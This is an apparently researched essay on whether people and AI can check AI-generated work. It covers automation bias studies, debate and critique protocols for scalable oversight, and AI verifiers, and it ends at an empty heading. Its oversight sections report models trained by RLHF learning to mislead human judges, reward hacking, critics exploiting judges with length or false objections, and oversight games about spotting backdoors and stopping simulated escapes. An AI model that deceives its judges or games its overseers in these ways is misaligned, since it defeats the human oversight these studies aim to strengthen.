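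Only 171 of the effect sizes came from experiments that also tested the AI alone. In those experiments, people working with AI did worse than the better of the person alone and the AI alone, with a g of −0.35. Leaving out eight outliers among the 54 experiments brings g to −0.20. The change from −0.23 to −0.35 isn't evidence that people are getting worse at working with AI, since the margins of error overlap and the studies differ. Results vary so much between experiments that the average is a poor guide to any particular job.

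### Better models and the same edited work

If people improve a weak AI's work but worsen a strong one's, their contribution should shrink as models get better. *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity* (Merali, 2025) tested this in a preregistered trial with over 500 consultants, data analysts and managers, most of them from Prolific, an online platform for research participants. Each had to report at least a year's experience and a salary above $40,000, and the screening rejected about 90% of applicants.

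Merali randomly assigned participants to work with no AI or with one of 13 language models. They did tasks from their own profession, such as analysing an A/B test or evaluating vendor contracts, which took about 26 minutes on average. Graders with more than five years' experience in the field scored the work out of 7. Participants earned $15 for an acceptable answer and another $15 for a score of 5 or more.

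For the tasks that needed only analysis and writing, Merali also had the graders score answers that 11 of the models produced alone.

| Who did the work | Average grade out of 7 |
|---|---|
| People without AI | 3.5 |
| Weaker models alone | 3.3 to 3.7 |
| People with weaker models | About 4.3 |
| Strongest models alone | 5.0 to 6.0 |
| People with the strongest models | About 4.3 |

Each tenfold increase in training compute, the amount of calculation used to train a model, raised the grade of the model's own answers by 0.51. The same increase did not clearly change the grade of the work people handed in when they used the models (−0.03, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly −0.33 to 0.27). Each year of model progress did cut the time people took per task by about 8%.

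Merali suggests that people settle for a fixed standard of quality. If so, that standard cost them money, because their average score was below the 5 needed for the bonus. Many of those with the best models would probably have earned more by handing in the model's answer unread.

Merali concludes that participants made the strongest models' output worse. The final grades were lower, but participants did not start from the model answers that the graders scored. They wrote their own prompts, and some may have asked for help with only part of the task. Poor prompts, as well as poor editing, could have lowered the grades.

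The trial was also limited to tasks that took an hour at most, and participants used a text chat without the tools that current AI agents have. The grades for unaided AI come from 109 answers, about ten per model. All the models date from 2025 or earlier. Stronger models would presumably widen the gap unless people have learned to use them better.

In a 2024 trial described in *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI*, 50 physicians had an hour to diagnose up to six written cases. Those with a language model had a median score of 76%, against 74% for those without, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The model alone scored 16 percentage points higher than the physicians who worked without it. *AI Consilium* (2026) reviews two later trials, from 2025 and 2026, in which AI improved doctors' scores, but doctors with AI did not reliably beat the AI alone in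 either trial.

### Is this really checking?

Most of these experiments test how well people take advice or edit. In more than 95% of the systems in the 2024 meta-analysis, a person saw the AI's input and then made the final decision. Merali's participants were writing with a chatbot. An auditor, such as a lawyer who checks contracts, looks for what is wrong in finished work, and has the source documents, tools for searching them and enough time to use them. A person could be bad at taking advice and at editing but still be good at auditing.

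One of Merali's tasks was close to an audit. A manager had to correct a report that a junior analyst had apparently written with AI, checking it against two long documents from the International Monetary Fund. But Merali classed this among the tasks that need outside tools, and compared people with unaided AI only on the other tasks. The finding that people make the best models' results worse therefore leaves out the task most like checking.

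There is also some evidence that people add more when they and the AI do different parts of a task. In their 2026 update, Vaccaro and colleagues found better results in studies that divided the work this way, but this was one of many comparisons, and those studies may have differed from the rest in other ways. The 2024 analysis had only three such experiments, and their effect (g = 0.22) could be due to chance.

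People can improve on AI when both do the whole task, as long as they work separately. The Max Planck Society's *Human–AI collectives make the most accurate medical diagnoses* describes a study of more than 40,000 diagnoses of over 2,100 written cases. Pooled diagnoses from people and AI systems were more accurate than those from people or AI systems alone, because the two made different errors. This supports the value of human judgment, but less so as a cheap check, since a doctor who diagnoses every patient from scratch costs as much as one who works without AI.

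Because of this objection, the experiments show less about thorough audits than about the quick reviews many firms buy, in which someone reads the AI's answer and decides whether to change it. But an auditor would also have to overcome the problems that make those reviews fail.

### Accepting wrong answers

Automation bias is the tendency to rely too much on automated output and discount evidence against it. It can lead people to follow wrong advice, or to miss a problem because the machine did not flag it.

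In the 2023 study *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch, Chen and colleagues had 27 radiologists grade 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, the standard scale for how suspicious a breast image looks. The radiologists saw suggested grades that they believed came from an AI system. The first ten suggestions were correct, which gave the radiologists reason to trust the system, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

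| Radiologists' experience | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but even the very experienced radiologists got most of the cases with misleading advice wrong. As *Augmentation or erosion?* points out, the AI was simulated, so the figures do not apply directly to practice. The table also compares correct advice with incorrect advice, not with no advice, so part of each gap comes from correct advice helping the radiologists.

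A newer experiment, *Automation bias in action* (Taib, Partridge and colleagues, 2026), tested breast screening readers with and without a commercial AI product. Ten readers from the British screening programme, with a median of 14 years' experience, examined 60 cases without AI, then examined the same cases six weeks later with the AI's marks on them. For cancers that the AI had missed, the median share that readers found fell from 71% without AI to 39% with it.

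Readers did better with AI even when it wrongly marked healthy breasts, correctly clearing 39% of those cases compared with 21% without it, so they seem to have looked at the marks and dismissed many of them. The harm came from cancers the AI left unmarked. Eye tracking showed that readers fixed their eyes on those images slightly less often with AI, 0.44 times a second instead of 0.47. That drop seems too small to explain why readers missed so many of these cancers, so they may also have seen suspicious areas and decided they weren't cancer.

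The study is small, and the researchers chose cases that the AI got wrong, including 14 of the 40 cancers. The same habits can help in ordinary use. In a 2025 experiment by Jessie Gommers and colleagues, reported in AuntMinnie's *AI helps radiologists focus on lesions more than entire breast on mammo*, radiologists were more accurate overall with AI support. They also spent more time on the areas the AI had flagged and less on the rest of the breast. Looking where the AI points saves time and finds cancers when the AI points to the right place, but it makes radiologists less useful as a check on what the AI has missed.

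Automation bias is more common with some people and tasks than with others. In a pathology experiment, *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), it occurred in only about 7% of cases, and AI improved performance overall. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found evidence of the bias in nine studies and none in four. Five of the nine used online workers with no stake in the task, while all four studies without the bias used experts on tasks from their own jobs. Lack of motivation may therefore explain some of the bias, but it can hardly explain all of it, since expert mammography readers showed it too.

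The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes an experiment in which 2,784 people labelled data with AI suggestions. They were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion when correcting it took extra work. According to research summarised in *Trusting the Tool* (2026), showing people the AI's reasons reduces over-reliance when checking the answer is easy compared with doing the task, but can otherwise increase it. People are thus most likely to accept a wrong answer when checking it is nearly as hard as doing the task, which is also when an automatic test is least likely to exist.

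### Rejecting right answers

A reviewer who distrusts the AI avoids these mistakes but makes others. For the 2022 working paper *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, Dell'Acqua hired 181 professional recruiters to assess 44 job applications each and decide which applicants had the mathematical ability for a software job. The applications came from an international survey that had tested people's mathematics, so Dell'Acqua knew the right answers.

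Some recruiters worked alone, while others received recommendations from an AI and knew roughly how accurate it was. The table covers the last 32 applications, after a practice round, and adjusts for differences between the recruiters.

| AI's own accuracy | How often recruiters followed it | Recruiters' accuracy | Seconds per application |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | – | 72.3% | 20 |
| 75% | 53% | 75.4% | 30 |
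| 85% | 74% | 74.4% | 19 |
| 100% | 85% | 84.8% | 19 |

The study is famous for the middle rows, where recruiters with the better AI spent 11 seconds less on each application than those with the worse one and were no more accurate. Dell'Acqua explains this with a model in which recruiters make an effort only when they are unsure. Suppose careful reading always gives the right answer, but a recruiter dislikes the effort as much as a 10% chance of being wrong. A recruiter who is 85% sure after seeing the AI's advice will read carefully and be right, while one who is 95% sure will accept the advice and be wrong one time in twenty. A more accurate AI can therefore lead to worse decisions, until it is accurate enough to make up for the recruiter's reduced effort.

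The evidence that better AI makes decisions worse is weak. The difference between 75.4% and 74.4% could easily be chance. A second measure, which gave recruiters credit for justified confidence, favoured the worse AI, with a result at about the usual threshold of statistical significance. In *Human-AI collaboration*, Collins (2024) doubts that this result would replicate, though he is more optimistic about the effect on time and effort.

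Collins also points to a much larger loss. The better AI was right 85% of the time, while recruiters who could overrule it were right 74% of the time. Collins thinks the obvious remedy is to remove the recruiters from the task, since being more attentive would not help if it led them to overrule good advice.

The last row shows this most clearly. These recruiters were told that the AI's recommendations were correct in more than 99% of cases. They still rejected 15% of the recommendations, and every rejection was a mistake because this AI made no errors. The more experienced recruiters gained the most from the worse AI and the least from the perfect one, apparently because they were more willing to trust their own judgment.

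A reviewer needs to know which of an AI's answers are wrong, not only how accurate it is on average. The AI's confidence level may not help much with this. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026), researchers gave people 122 questions on which an AI had low confidence, and it had answered 76 of them incorrectly. Participants who saw the AI's answers adopted the wrong ones more than half the time.

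### Rare errors and when to stop looking

The imperfect AI in all these experiments was wrong often, because researchers need errors to study. The simulated mammography system was wrong in 30% of cases in its main test, and the recruiters' imperfect AIs were wrong in 15% and 25% of cases. A firm that uses a good AI system may see one error in fifty cases or one in five hundred, and people are worse at finding things that are rare.

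Psychologists have studied for decades how well people detect rare signals. According to the summary in *Explanatory Engagement Under Rare Anomalous Failure* (2026), detection gets worse as the signal becomes rarer and as the watch goes on. People who search images at their own pace have the same problem. Jeremy Wolfe, a Harvard professor of ophthalmology and radiology, told Diagnostic Imaging (2025) that people who read medical images miss a larger share of cancers as cancers become less common.

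Part of this is a reasonable response to how rare errors are. Signal detection theory distinguishes between a reviewer's ability to tell errors from good work and how much evidence they require before reporting an error. When errors are rare, most suspicious-looking passages are harmless, so a sensible reviewer requires more evidence. That reduces false alarms but lets more real errors through.

This means that d tends to fall when p falls. In the earlier example, with one draft in fifty wrong, lowering d from 0.6 to 0.4 would reduce the value of the check from −$27.80 to −$31.80.

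A firm can raise the share of problem items among those people check by letting software clear the safest items and sending people only the rest, but this has a limited effect. In Wolfe's example, about 0.4% of women screened have the disease. Even if AI could safely clear half of the cases, the rate among the rest would rise only to about 0.8%.

Reviewers must also decide when to stop checking, and finding no errors is a poor guide to when they should. If one draft in ten is wrong and a reviewer catches 60% of the faulty ones, a draft that passes review has a 4.3% chance of being wrong. A reviewer who believes she catches 90% would put that chance at 1.1% and see no reason to read on. She is unlikely to discover that she overestimated her catch rate unless a faulty draft she passed causes a problem.

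Participants interviewed for *Looks Fine to Me* (2026) checked the AI's work more or less carefully depending on the stakes, the time available, their interest in the task and their confidence in the AI. This is partly sensible, but some said they approved actions and asked for fixes without thinking about the content, and paid attention only to whether the final result worked. One participant became more careful after the AI cited an article that did not exist.

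One partial remedy for some of these problems is to form a judgment before seeing the AI's. In *What should we teach radiology residents now that the algorithm reads too?*, Filippo Pesapane, a breast radiologist in Milan, recommends this to trainees. In experiments summarised in *Trusting the Tool*, people who committed to an answer first relied less on wrong advice. Forming a judgment first adds less than a minute to reading a mammogram, but for a contract it would mean drafting the contract, which would remove most of the saving from AI.

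### How to test an audit

A direct test would take a large set of documents written by AI and randomly assign each one to be accepted unread, read quickly, or checked by an auditor with the source documents, search tools and several hours. Auditors would earn more for each real error they found and lose money for false alarms. A separate panel, with more time and preferably knowledge of how things turned out, would determine which documents were wrong.

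The results should include d, f and the time spent. The experiment should also vary how common errors are without telling the auditors, which becomes expensive when errors are rare. To measure a catch rate of about 60% to within ten percentage points, researchers need about 92 faulty drafts. If one draft in ten is faulty, the auditors have to read about 920 drafts, but if one in fifty is faulty, they have to read about 4,600. If the drafts are contracts that take a lawyer an hour each at $300 an hour, the larger test would cost about $1.4 million.

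Adding more errors would make the test cheaper, but it would also make it easier, because auditors who keep finding errors stay alert. Firms could test reviewers during their ordinary work with a method that Margondai and colleagues suggest. They would plant known errors among the items that reviewers already check and count how many the reviewers find. A firm that reviews 1,000 contracts a month and plants an error in 2% of them would have its 92 cases in about five months, at little extra cost. The planted errors would have to resemble the plausible mistakes that AI makes, and before the contracts went out, someone would have to remove any that the reviewers missed. The firm would also need to check a sample of the reviewers' other changes, because planted errors measure only d, and a reviewer who finds every one may still be spoiling good clauses.

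## Can AI assistance help people check work they could not produce?

A test with planted errors works only if someone knows where the errors are. For some AI work, nobody will know where the errors are, because the system that produced it is more capable than anyone available to review it. Scalable oversight refers to methods meant to let a weaker judge supervise a stronger AI system. Most of these methods use AI to help the judge, so a person might be able to keep checking work long after losing the ability to produce it.

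Researchers want AI-assisted checking mainly for training models. Developers reward a model for answers that a judge approves, so a judge who misses mistakes rewards them. A company deciding whether to rely on an AI-written contract has much the same problem, because its reviewer may also miss mistakes.

### Consultancy, debate and critique

Suppose a supplier wants to know whether a 40-clause contract caps its liability for late delivery. The person who must decide is not a lawyer and has far less expertise in contracts than the AI systems that can help.

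In consultancy, one AI system argues for one answer and the judge may question it. For example, the system might say that clause 14 of a contract caps liability at 10% of the price. The judge finds the cap in clause 14 and accepts the answer. If a definition elsewhere limits what clause 14 covers, the judge will learn about it only if they think to ask. Researchers use consultancy as a baseline, and usually make the consultant argue for the wrong answer half the time, so a judge who always agrees with it is right 50% of the time.

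In debate, two AI systems argue for opposite answers. Researchers often call them Alice and Bob:

1. Alice argues that clause 14 caps the liability.
2. Bob replies that clause 14 covers only "Losses", and that the definition on page 2 excludes losses from delay.
3. Alice answers that clause 31 extends the cap to delays.
4. Bob points out that clause 31 applies only to delays the buyer causes.
5. The judge reads clause 31 and decides who is right about it.

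The judge has read three passages instead of 40 clauses, and did not need to know in advance where to look.

Critique is simpler. A second AI system looks for mistakes in the first one's answer, and the judge reads the answer and the criticism without further exchange. In the example, the judge would stop after step 2 and correctly reject Alice's answer. But if clause 31 had covered all delays, stopping there would have been a mistake. This is the main reason to let Alice reply.

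### Why a lie might be harder to defend than to expose

Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed debate in *AI safety via debate* (2018), on the premise that lying convincingly is harder than refuting a lie. This is plausible in contract review, for example, where a single bad clause is enough to reject a contract. In a debate, one AI system defends the contract, and a second has the skill to find a bad clause and is rewarded for finding it. If the second system is as capable as the first and still finds nothing, the judge has better evidence that the contract is sound than she would get from an hour of reading it herself.

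Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026), in *Debate is efficient with your time*, worked out how little a judge would have to read. They define the debate query complexity of a yes-or-no problem as the smallest number of bits, or single ones and zeros, that a judge must look at to reach the right verdict whenever the honest debater argues as well as possible. Their main technique is cross-examination. Alice writes down the result of every step in a calculation, and Bob names one step that does not follow from its inputs. The judge checks only that step. Naming one of s steps takes log₂(s) bits, and checking it takes three more, for the step's result and its two inputs:

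debate query complexity ≤ log₂(s) + 3

The judge therefore needs to read about 23 bits for a calculation of a million steps, and about 33 for one of a billion. Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that for every problem debate can settle efficiently, the number of bits grows only with the logarithm of the problem's size. Such problems include all those in NP and, most theorists believe, much harder ones. The researchers' summary is somewhat optimistic in saying that about 20 queries are enough for an input of a million bits, however complex the problem. If the number of steps in the judge's own calculation is the cube of the input's size, the formula gives about 63 queries.

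The proof assumes that the debaters can solve any problem and that the judge never misreads a step. In practice, Bob may be sure that Alice is wrong without being able to say where. In 2020 Beth Barnes described this as the problem of obfuscated arguments, in which a dishonest debater can easily produce a long argument whose flaw the opponent cannot find in a reasonable time.

*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) proposes a way around this for some questions. For example, Alice claims that most of the 99 published papers on a subject support an assumption. If she lists 66 that do, but fewer than half of the 99 actually do, at least 17 of her 66 must be false. Bob can check one at random and catch her about a quarter of the time. But if she lists only 50, a single false one overturns her claim, and Bob may have to check all 50 to find it. Under the proposed rules,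 Alice loses if Bob shows that her argument is this sensitive to small errors.

Li and colleagues measure sensitivity with a number ρ, which is 4 when Alice claims two-thirds of the papers and 50 when she claims 50 of them. If each paper depends on further evidence, the debate continues down through d levels until a person judges one small claim. A single run catches a lie with a probability of at least 1/ρ^d. With ρ = 4 and three levels, that is one in 64, so about 190 runs, each ending in one human judgment, would catch a lie 95% of the time. Checking everything would take about 970,000 judgments (99³). Li and colleagues also prove that no protocol can do substantially better if it can use human judgment only by asking questions and receiving answers.

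The rule suits conclusions that rest on a lot of overlapping evidence. Approving a contract is different, because one bad clause in 40 makes the approval wrong. If Bob had to guess, he would find that clause one time in 40, and Alice's claim would probably count as too sensitive even if the contract were sound. For contracts, debate depends on whether Bob can recognise a bad clause when he reads it.

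The judge can make mistakes too, even on small questions. In *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (Zhang, Foster and Sedoc, 2026), a person puts a series of small checks to a single AI system and rejects its claim if any fails. Extra checks expose more false claims but give a true claim more chances to fail. For example, if each check exposes a false claim half the time, only 3% of false claims pass five checks. But if the person wrongly fails a true claim on one check in 20, five checks reject 23% of true claims and ten reject 40%. Breaking a review into pieces therefore helps only if people are much more reliable on the pieces than on the whole.

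### What human judges did

In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) recount early experiments in which AI-written criticism helped people find flaws in summaries (Saunders and colleagues, 2022) and in computer code (OpenAI's CriticGPT, 2024), although the AI critics sometimes invented problems.

Debate first succeeded on questions about a story that the debaters could quote but the judges could not read in full. It beat consultancy with human debaters in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael and colleagues, 2023), and with AI debaters in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan and colleagues, 2024). The advantage shrinks when judges can see the whole story, so some of it came from debaters quoting passages the judges could not otherwise see. In 2024, Kenton and colleagues used AI judges on tasks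 where nothing was hidden from them, and found smaller and less consistent gains.

Two newer experiments used questions on which people already had opinions. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman, Issaka and colleagues, 2025), 68 people judged claims about COVID-19, such as that homemade masks block fewer particles than surgical ones. Half held mainstream views on the disease and half were sceptics. They completed 448 debates and 448 consultancies with GPT-4o, each lasting about 11 minutes.

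In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) had 507 participants judge claims about ten unfamiliar scientific and technological developments. Claude Opus 4.5 played the debaters and the consultant. The researchers arranged each group so that about half its members started with a mistaken belief about the general topic.

| Help the judges had | Right before | Right after |
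|---|---|---|
| Debate (Rahman and colleagues) | 63.2% | 70.1% |
| Consultancy (Rahman and colleagues) | 61.4% | 60.0% |
| Debate (Carro and colleagues) | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| Consultancy (Carro and colleagues) | 51.25% | 48.75% |
| Debate, then a vote weighted by confidence (Carro and colleagues) | 45.8% | 65.3% |

Debate helped judges in both experiments, while consultancy didn't help in either. The COVID-19 results show that a consultant can mislead judges. Judges ended up right about 84% of the time when the consultant argued for the truth, but only 37% of the time when it argued for a falsehood, as calculated from the published breakdown. Half of the judges who were initially right changed their minds after a consultant argued against them.

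The 16-point gain in the newer experiment is less impressive than it looks. With two possible answers, 57.6% is little better than guessing. The percentages are consistent with a group of 92 people, which would give a margin of error of about ten points either way. The group also began below 50%, so guessing at random after the debate would have raised its accuracy to about 50% on average, enough to produce more than half of the gain. The consultancy group started at 51.25%, so guessing would not have raised its accuracy on average.

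Weighted voting did better, but its 65.3% is the accuracy of small groups whose decisions Carro and colleagues calculated afterwards by combining individual answers. Accuracy was 63.0% before people discussed the debate and 62.2% after, so discussion did not help. Judges who were at least 85% confident after a debate were right 75% of the time, though only about 28% of judgments were that confident. A firm could act on those judgments and send the rest to someone else.

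Neither experiment shows that a firm should use debate to get correct answers. Five commercial AI models that Carro and colleagues tested were right 85% to 93% of the time before seeing any debate, far more often than people were after one. Debate clearly improved only one of the five. Rahman and colleagues found that AI judges with human-like profiles were right 78.5% of the time after a debate, compared with 70.1% for people. Debate is meant for cases in which nobody can trust the AI's own answer, perhaps because the system has an incentive to mislead. The experiments imitate this by making one side argue for a falsehood, and so far they show that people can somewhat resist deliberate deception.

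In ordinary work, people use AI systems that are usually right. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, reproduced this condition by giving 192 people difficult questions on which GPT-4 was right 75% of the time and telling them it was usually but not always right. Half of them read the model's arguments for both answers before talking to it. Reading the arguments made them more accurate when the model was wrong, but not overall. In a second study, people researched the model's answers online and became more confident in them, including the wrong ones.

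Recchia and colleagues also re-examined a 2022 experiment in which people talking to an AI model had done better than both the model alone and people without it. On factual questions, participants who asked the model more than one thing were less likely to be right. Participants overall may have succeeded by answering what they knew and accepting the model's answer to everything else, which works only while people know things the model does not.

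*Agentic Scaffolding Amplifies Sycophantic Behavior in Large Language Models* (2026) warns of another weakness in asking an AI system to reconsider. Models trained to please people may treat a challenge as a sign that their answer was wrong and give way to a person who is mistaken. A debater with a fixed side cannot give way like this, but it can exploit the judge's cognitive biases. In 121 of the 196 trials (62%) in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (2026), judges sided with a debater whose argument targeted such a bias. Judges who relied on physical evidence tended to be more accurate, though that finding comes from a small sample.

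### How large a gap can oversight bridge?

Experiments with people cannot easily vary how far the judge lags behind the debaters, so researchers use weaker AI models as stand-ins for human judges. Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, measured the gap with Elo ratings, which chess players use to predict results. If the overseer has rating G and the system it oversees has rating H, then

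chance that the overseer wins = 1 / (1 + 10^((H − G)/400))

An overseer wins half its contests against an equally rated opponent and about 9% against one rated 400 points higher. Each model received one rating for general ability, based on users' votes between pairs of chatbot answers, and separate ratings for overseeing and for evading oversight in four games. A gap in general ability does not determine the result of a game, because some games favour the overseer.

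Engels and colleagues then calculated what would happen if a trusted model oversaw a slightly stronger one, which oversaw a still stronger one, and so on up to a system 400 general points above the first. The whole process succeeds only if oversight works at every step.

| Game | What the overseer must do | Chance of success at a gap of 400 |
|---|---|---|
| Debate | Pick the debater who is right | 51.7% |
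| Mafia | Identify the hidden enemy in a group | 13.5% |
| Backdoor code | Spot a fault hidden in a program | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Stop a simulated AI from escaping | 9.4% |

Debate has a much higher success rate than the other games only because a judge who guesses is right half the time, whereas guessing almost never works in the others. Success generally falls further as the gap widens, although in debate it cannot fall much below 50%. More hopefully, stronger models were better at judging debates, and stronger debaters were no harder to judge. The models date from early 2025 and were told to play the villain, so the percentages are a poor forecast for any real system.

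More recently, Elasky and colleagues studied when a critic helps a weak judge, testing five pairs of models on programming problems and visual logic puzzles. In each pair, the stronger model proposed and criticised solutions, and the weaker one judged them. Adding a critic reduced the share of wrong solutions that the judge approved by 7 to 10 percentage points in three pairs and made no difference in the other two.

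Debate helped when the critic was better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones and the judge checked the critic's claims against the problem. In the two pairs without a benefit, the critic was no better than the judge, and the judge did much less checking of its own once it had a criticism to read. Five pairs are too few to establish a rule. A strong AI critic would often meet the first condition when the judge is a person, but people who check AI work often fail to look for themselves, as the second condition requires.

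Elasky and colleagues also found that rebuttals added no measurable improvement. A single critique gave most of the benefit at a lower cost. If people respond the same way, the contract example could usually end at step 2.

### Models that learn to convince the judge

Judges face a harder problem when their verdicts also train the model. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, a reward model learns to predict people's ratings, and its scores guide training. If people approve some wrong answers, training can make such answers more common.

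In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) trained models to answer questions about long stories and to write programs, using automatic stand-ins for human approval. People then judged work the models had produced before and after training, with three minutes for each answer and ten for each program. Training improved accuracy little or not at all, but people accepted far more of the wrong work after training than before.

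| Task and source of reward | Wrong work accepted before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Story questions, reward model built for the task | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Story questions, general reward model | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programs, reward for passing the two simplest tests | 29.6% | 47.9% |

The trained models invented more convincing evidence for their answers. Their faulty programs were harder to read and often passed every test that the evaluators wrote. The evaluators spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs than on the original's, so they did not miss the faults through lack of effort.

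Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, object that the training was unrealistic. The software cut the stories so short that in about 86% to 88% of cases the model could not have worked out the answer, and the reward model was not given the story. When they fixed these problems in one of the three set-ups and used a newer model, training raised accuracy from 49% to 72%, and the reward no longer rose at the expense of accuracy. They did not repeat the tests with people or retrain the programming model.

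*Do Language Models Really Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF?*, a longer version of the critique, includes a reply from the original researchers, who say that real evaluators seldom have time to check a long source and that many developers cut inputs short. Both sides accept that training on approval can reward misleading answers. The original experiment shows that people can become worse at judging a model's answers after the model is trained, but it is a poor guide to how often ordinary training has this effect. It is most relevant where the judge cannot see enough to tell whether an answer is right, which is where researchers want scalable oversight.

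Debate may reduce the problem, because a critic can point out the tricks. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, trained a Gemini model on mathematics problems, with a weaker Gemini model as judge. Without a critic, the model learned to win approval for wrong answers. Its accuracy peaked at 72.6% and then declined. With a critic, accuracy peaked at 74.7% and stayed near that level. Training on the correct answers reached 77.3%, so the critic closed about 45% of the gap between that result and the peak without a critic.

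The critic also learned to exploit the judge. In early runs it wrote longer and longer criticisms and won almost every time, because the judge favoured length. Kenton and colleagues solved this by limiting criticisms to 150 words, though they note that a short limit can also exclude useful explanation. They think training through debate will probably lead to this kind of exploitation unless developers act to prevent it. In a similar experiment by Wells and colleagues in 2026, the critic learned to win with false objections, even as the main model's answers improved.

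### More valuable judgments, and fewer of them

If these methods come to work well, they will change both what a human check is worth and how much human time it takes. In the earlier example with one draft in fifty wrong, an unaided check cost $30 and lost $27.80 overall. Imagine that an AI critic directs the checker to the one passage that matters, so that she catches 90% of errors instead of 60%, spoils 1% of good drafts instead of 5%, and needs a tenth of the time. Ignoring the cost of the critic, the check is now worth

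0.02 × 0.9 × $1,000 − 0.98 × 0.01 × $200 − $3 = $13.04

The most a client would rationally pay for a check of one draft rises from $2.20 to about $16, while the time it takes falls to a tenth. Each minute of the checker's time is therefore much more valuable to the client, but a company has to buy ten times as many checks to keep her equally busy.

The company in the earlier example was spending $3,000 a month to check 100 of its 1,000 contracts. At $3 each, AI-assisted checks are worth buying for every contract, so the company might check all 1,000 for the same $3,000. It would get ten times as many checks, and the checkers would earn no more in total. If its output had grown only fivefold, to 500 contracts, checking them all would cost $1,500 and the checkers would lose half their work.

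The theory of debate implies that AI assistance reduces the judge's work even more when AI produces bigger pieces of work instead of more of them. Under the formula from Brown-Cohen and colleagues, making a million-step calculation a thousand times longer adds only ten bits to what the judge must examine. Checking 1,000 separate contracts does not bring the same reduction, because each contract needs its own verdict. Demand for human judgment would therefore remain stronger in work that consists of many small, unrelated decisions than in large projects that end in a single decision.

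Some of the evidence suggests that clients have reason to buy more judgments. The largest improvement among human judges came from voting, which requires several people to read the same debate, and the protocol from Li and colleagues can take many runs to catch one lie. But assistance also lets more people do the checking. The judge in the contract debate only had to read clause 31 and decide whether it covers delays that the buyer did not cause. Far more people can do that than can review a supply contract, so competition among them could keep the fee low even when the client would pay much more.

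## Can AI do the checking instead of people?

The judge in the contract debate, who only has to read clause 31, could be another AI system. In the COVID-19 experiment by Rahman and colleagues, AI judges with human-like profiles were already more accurate after a debate than people were. If checking is also easier than producing for a language model, the cheapest way to correct one model's mistakes is to have a model check the work. A generation-verification gap inside a model is therefore a reason to let AI check AI, and does not by itself create a role for people.

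People have a role in checking only if they catch errors that AI checkers miss. How well a lawyer finds errors in drafts that no AI has checked is a poor guide to how many of those missed errors she would catch.

### Models that recognise answers they cannot give

Davidson and colleagues, at the Swiss university EPFL, studied how the gap arises for facts. They invented 150 facts that could not have been in any model's earlier training data, such as "Hoibalbali cures Blue Striped Axzazari disease". They then trained two sizes of model from each of four open families (Gemma, Qwen, Phi and Llama) on ten wordings of every fact. During training, they asked the models to name the cure, to confirm the right one and to reject a wrong one.

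Models in every family and at both sizes could verify the facts before they could produce them. The gap generally closed with enough training, though it persisted throughout in one small Phi model. When the researchers then trained the models on unrelated facts, the ability to produce the invented answers collapsed, while the ability to verify them faded more slowly.

When the models were trained on a new answer to replace an old one, they gave the new answer but still accepted the old one as correct, because nothing in the training text ruled it out. The commercial models GPT 5.4 and Gemini 3 had a milder form of this problem. They were worse at rejecting a song that had held a chart position a week earlier or later than at rejecting another song from the top ten. An AI checker with this weakness might approve a contract that relies on a repealed rule.

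The gap can still be useful. Asked for the scores of basketball games from around 2013, GPT 5.4 was right half the time. Shown a score, it accepted the right one 80% of the time and rejected a wrong one 88% of the time. Davidson and colleagues calculate that if two people disagreed about a score and asked the model about both versions, it would back only the right one in 70% of cases and only the wrong one in 2.4%. (They multiply the two rates, which assumes that the model's two verdicts are independent.)

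The gap does not appear on every task. Davidson and colleagues note earlier work that found no gap on Natural Questions, a collection of questions people typed into Google, and some cases in which models were better at producing answers than at judging them. In difficult mathematics, *Hard2Verify* (2025) reports that three models judged their own solution steps correctly more often than they produced correct steps, on all but a few problems. They therefore rejected more wrong steps than correct ones, which a human reviewer must also do to improve on an AI's work.

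Even a good AI checker can be unreliable when correct work is rare. *Scaling Generative Verifiers For Natural Language Mathematical Proof Verification And Selection* (2025) tested GPT-5 on 48 proofs that a weaker model wrote for two hard olympiad problems. All 48 were seriously flawed. GPT-5 rejected 41 (85%), but every proof it approved was wrong. The paper concluded that hard, high-stakes cases need human verification. That conclusion is weaker now in mathematics, because newer models can write proofs for the proof-checking program Lean to check, but most fields have no similar tool.

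### Combining imperfect checkers

If one AI checker is unreliable, a firm can use several. *Shrinking the Generation-Verification Gap with Weak Verifiers* (2025) applies this to a model that makes many attempts at a question. Often one attempt is right but nobody can tell which, a failure of checking that the researchers call the "generation-verification gap". Their method, Weaver, combines the scores of many weak verifiers. It did better than choosing the most common answer and shrank the gap by 14.5% on average.

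Simply averaging the scores did not work reliably, because some verifiers are much better than others. The standard statistical rule for independent verifiers weights each one's vote by ln(a/(1 − a)), where a is its accuracy. A verifier that is right 90% of the time gets a weight of 2.2, and one that is right 60% of the time gets 0.4, so six of the weaker verifiers can outvote the better one.

Another method is to give each checker a different job. *Solving Inequality Proofs with Large Language Models* (2025) uses one AI judge to check the final answer and four to look for particular kinds of faulty steps. Together they matched human grading closely, with an F1 score of 0.93, where 1 means no missed or false detections.

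### Why a second check may add little

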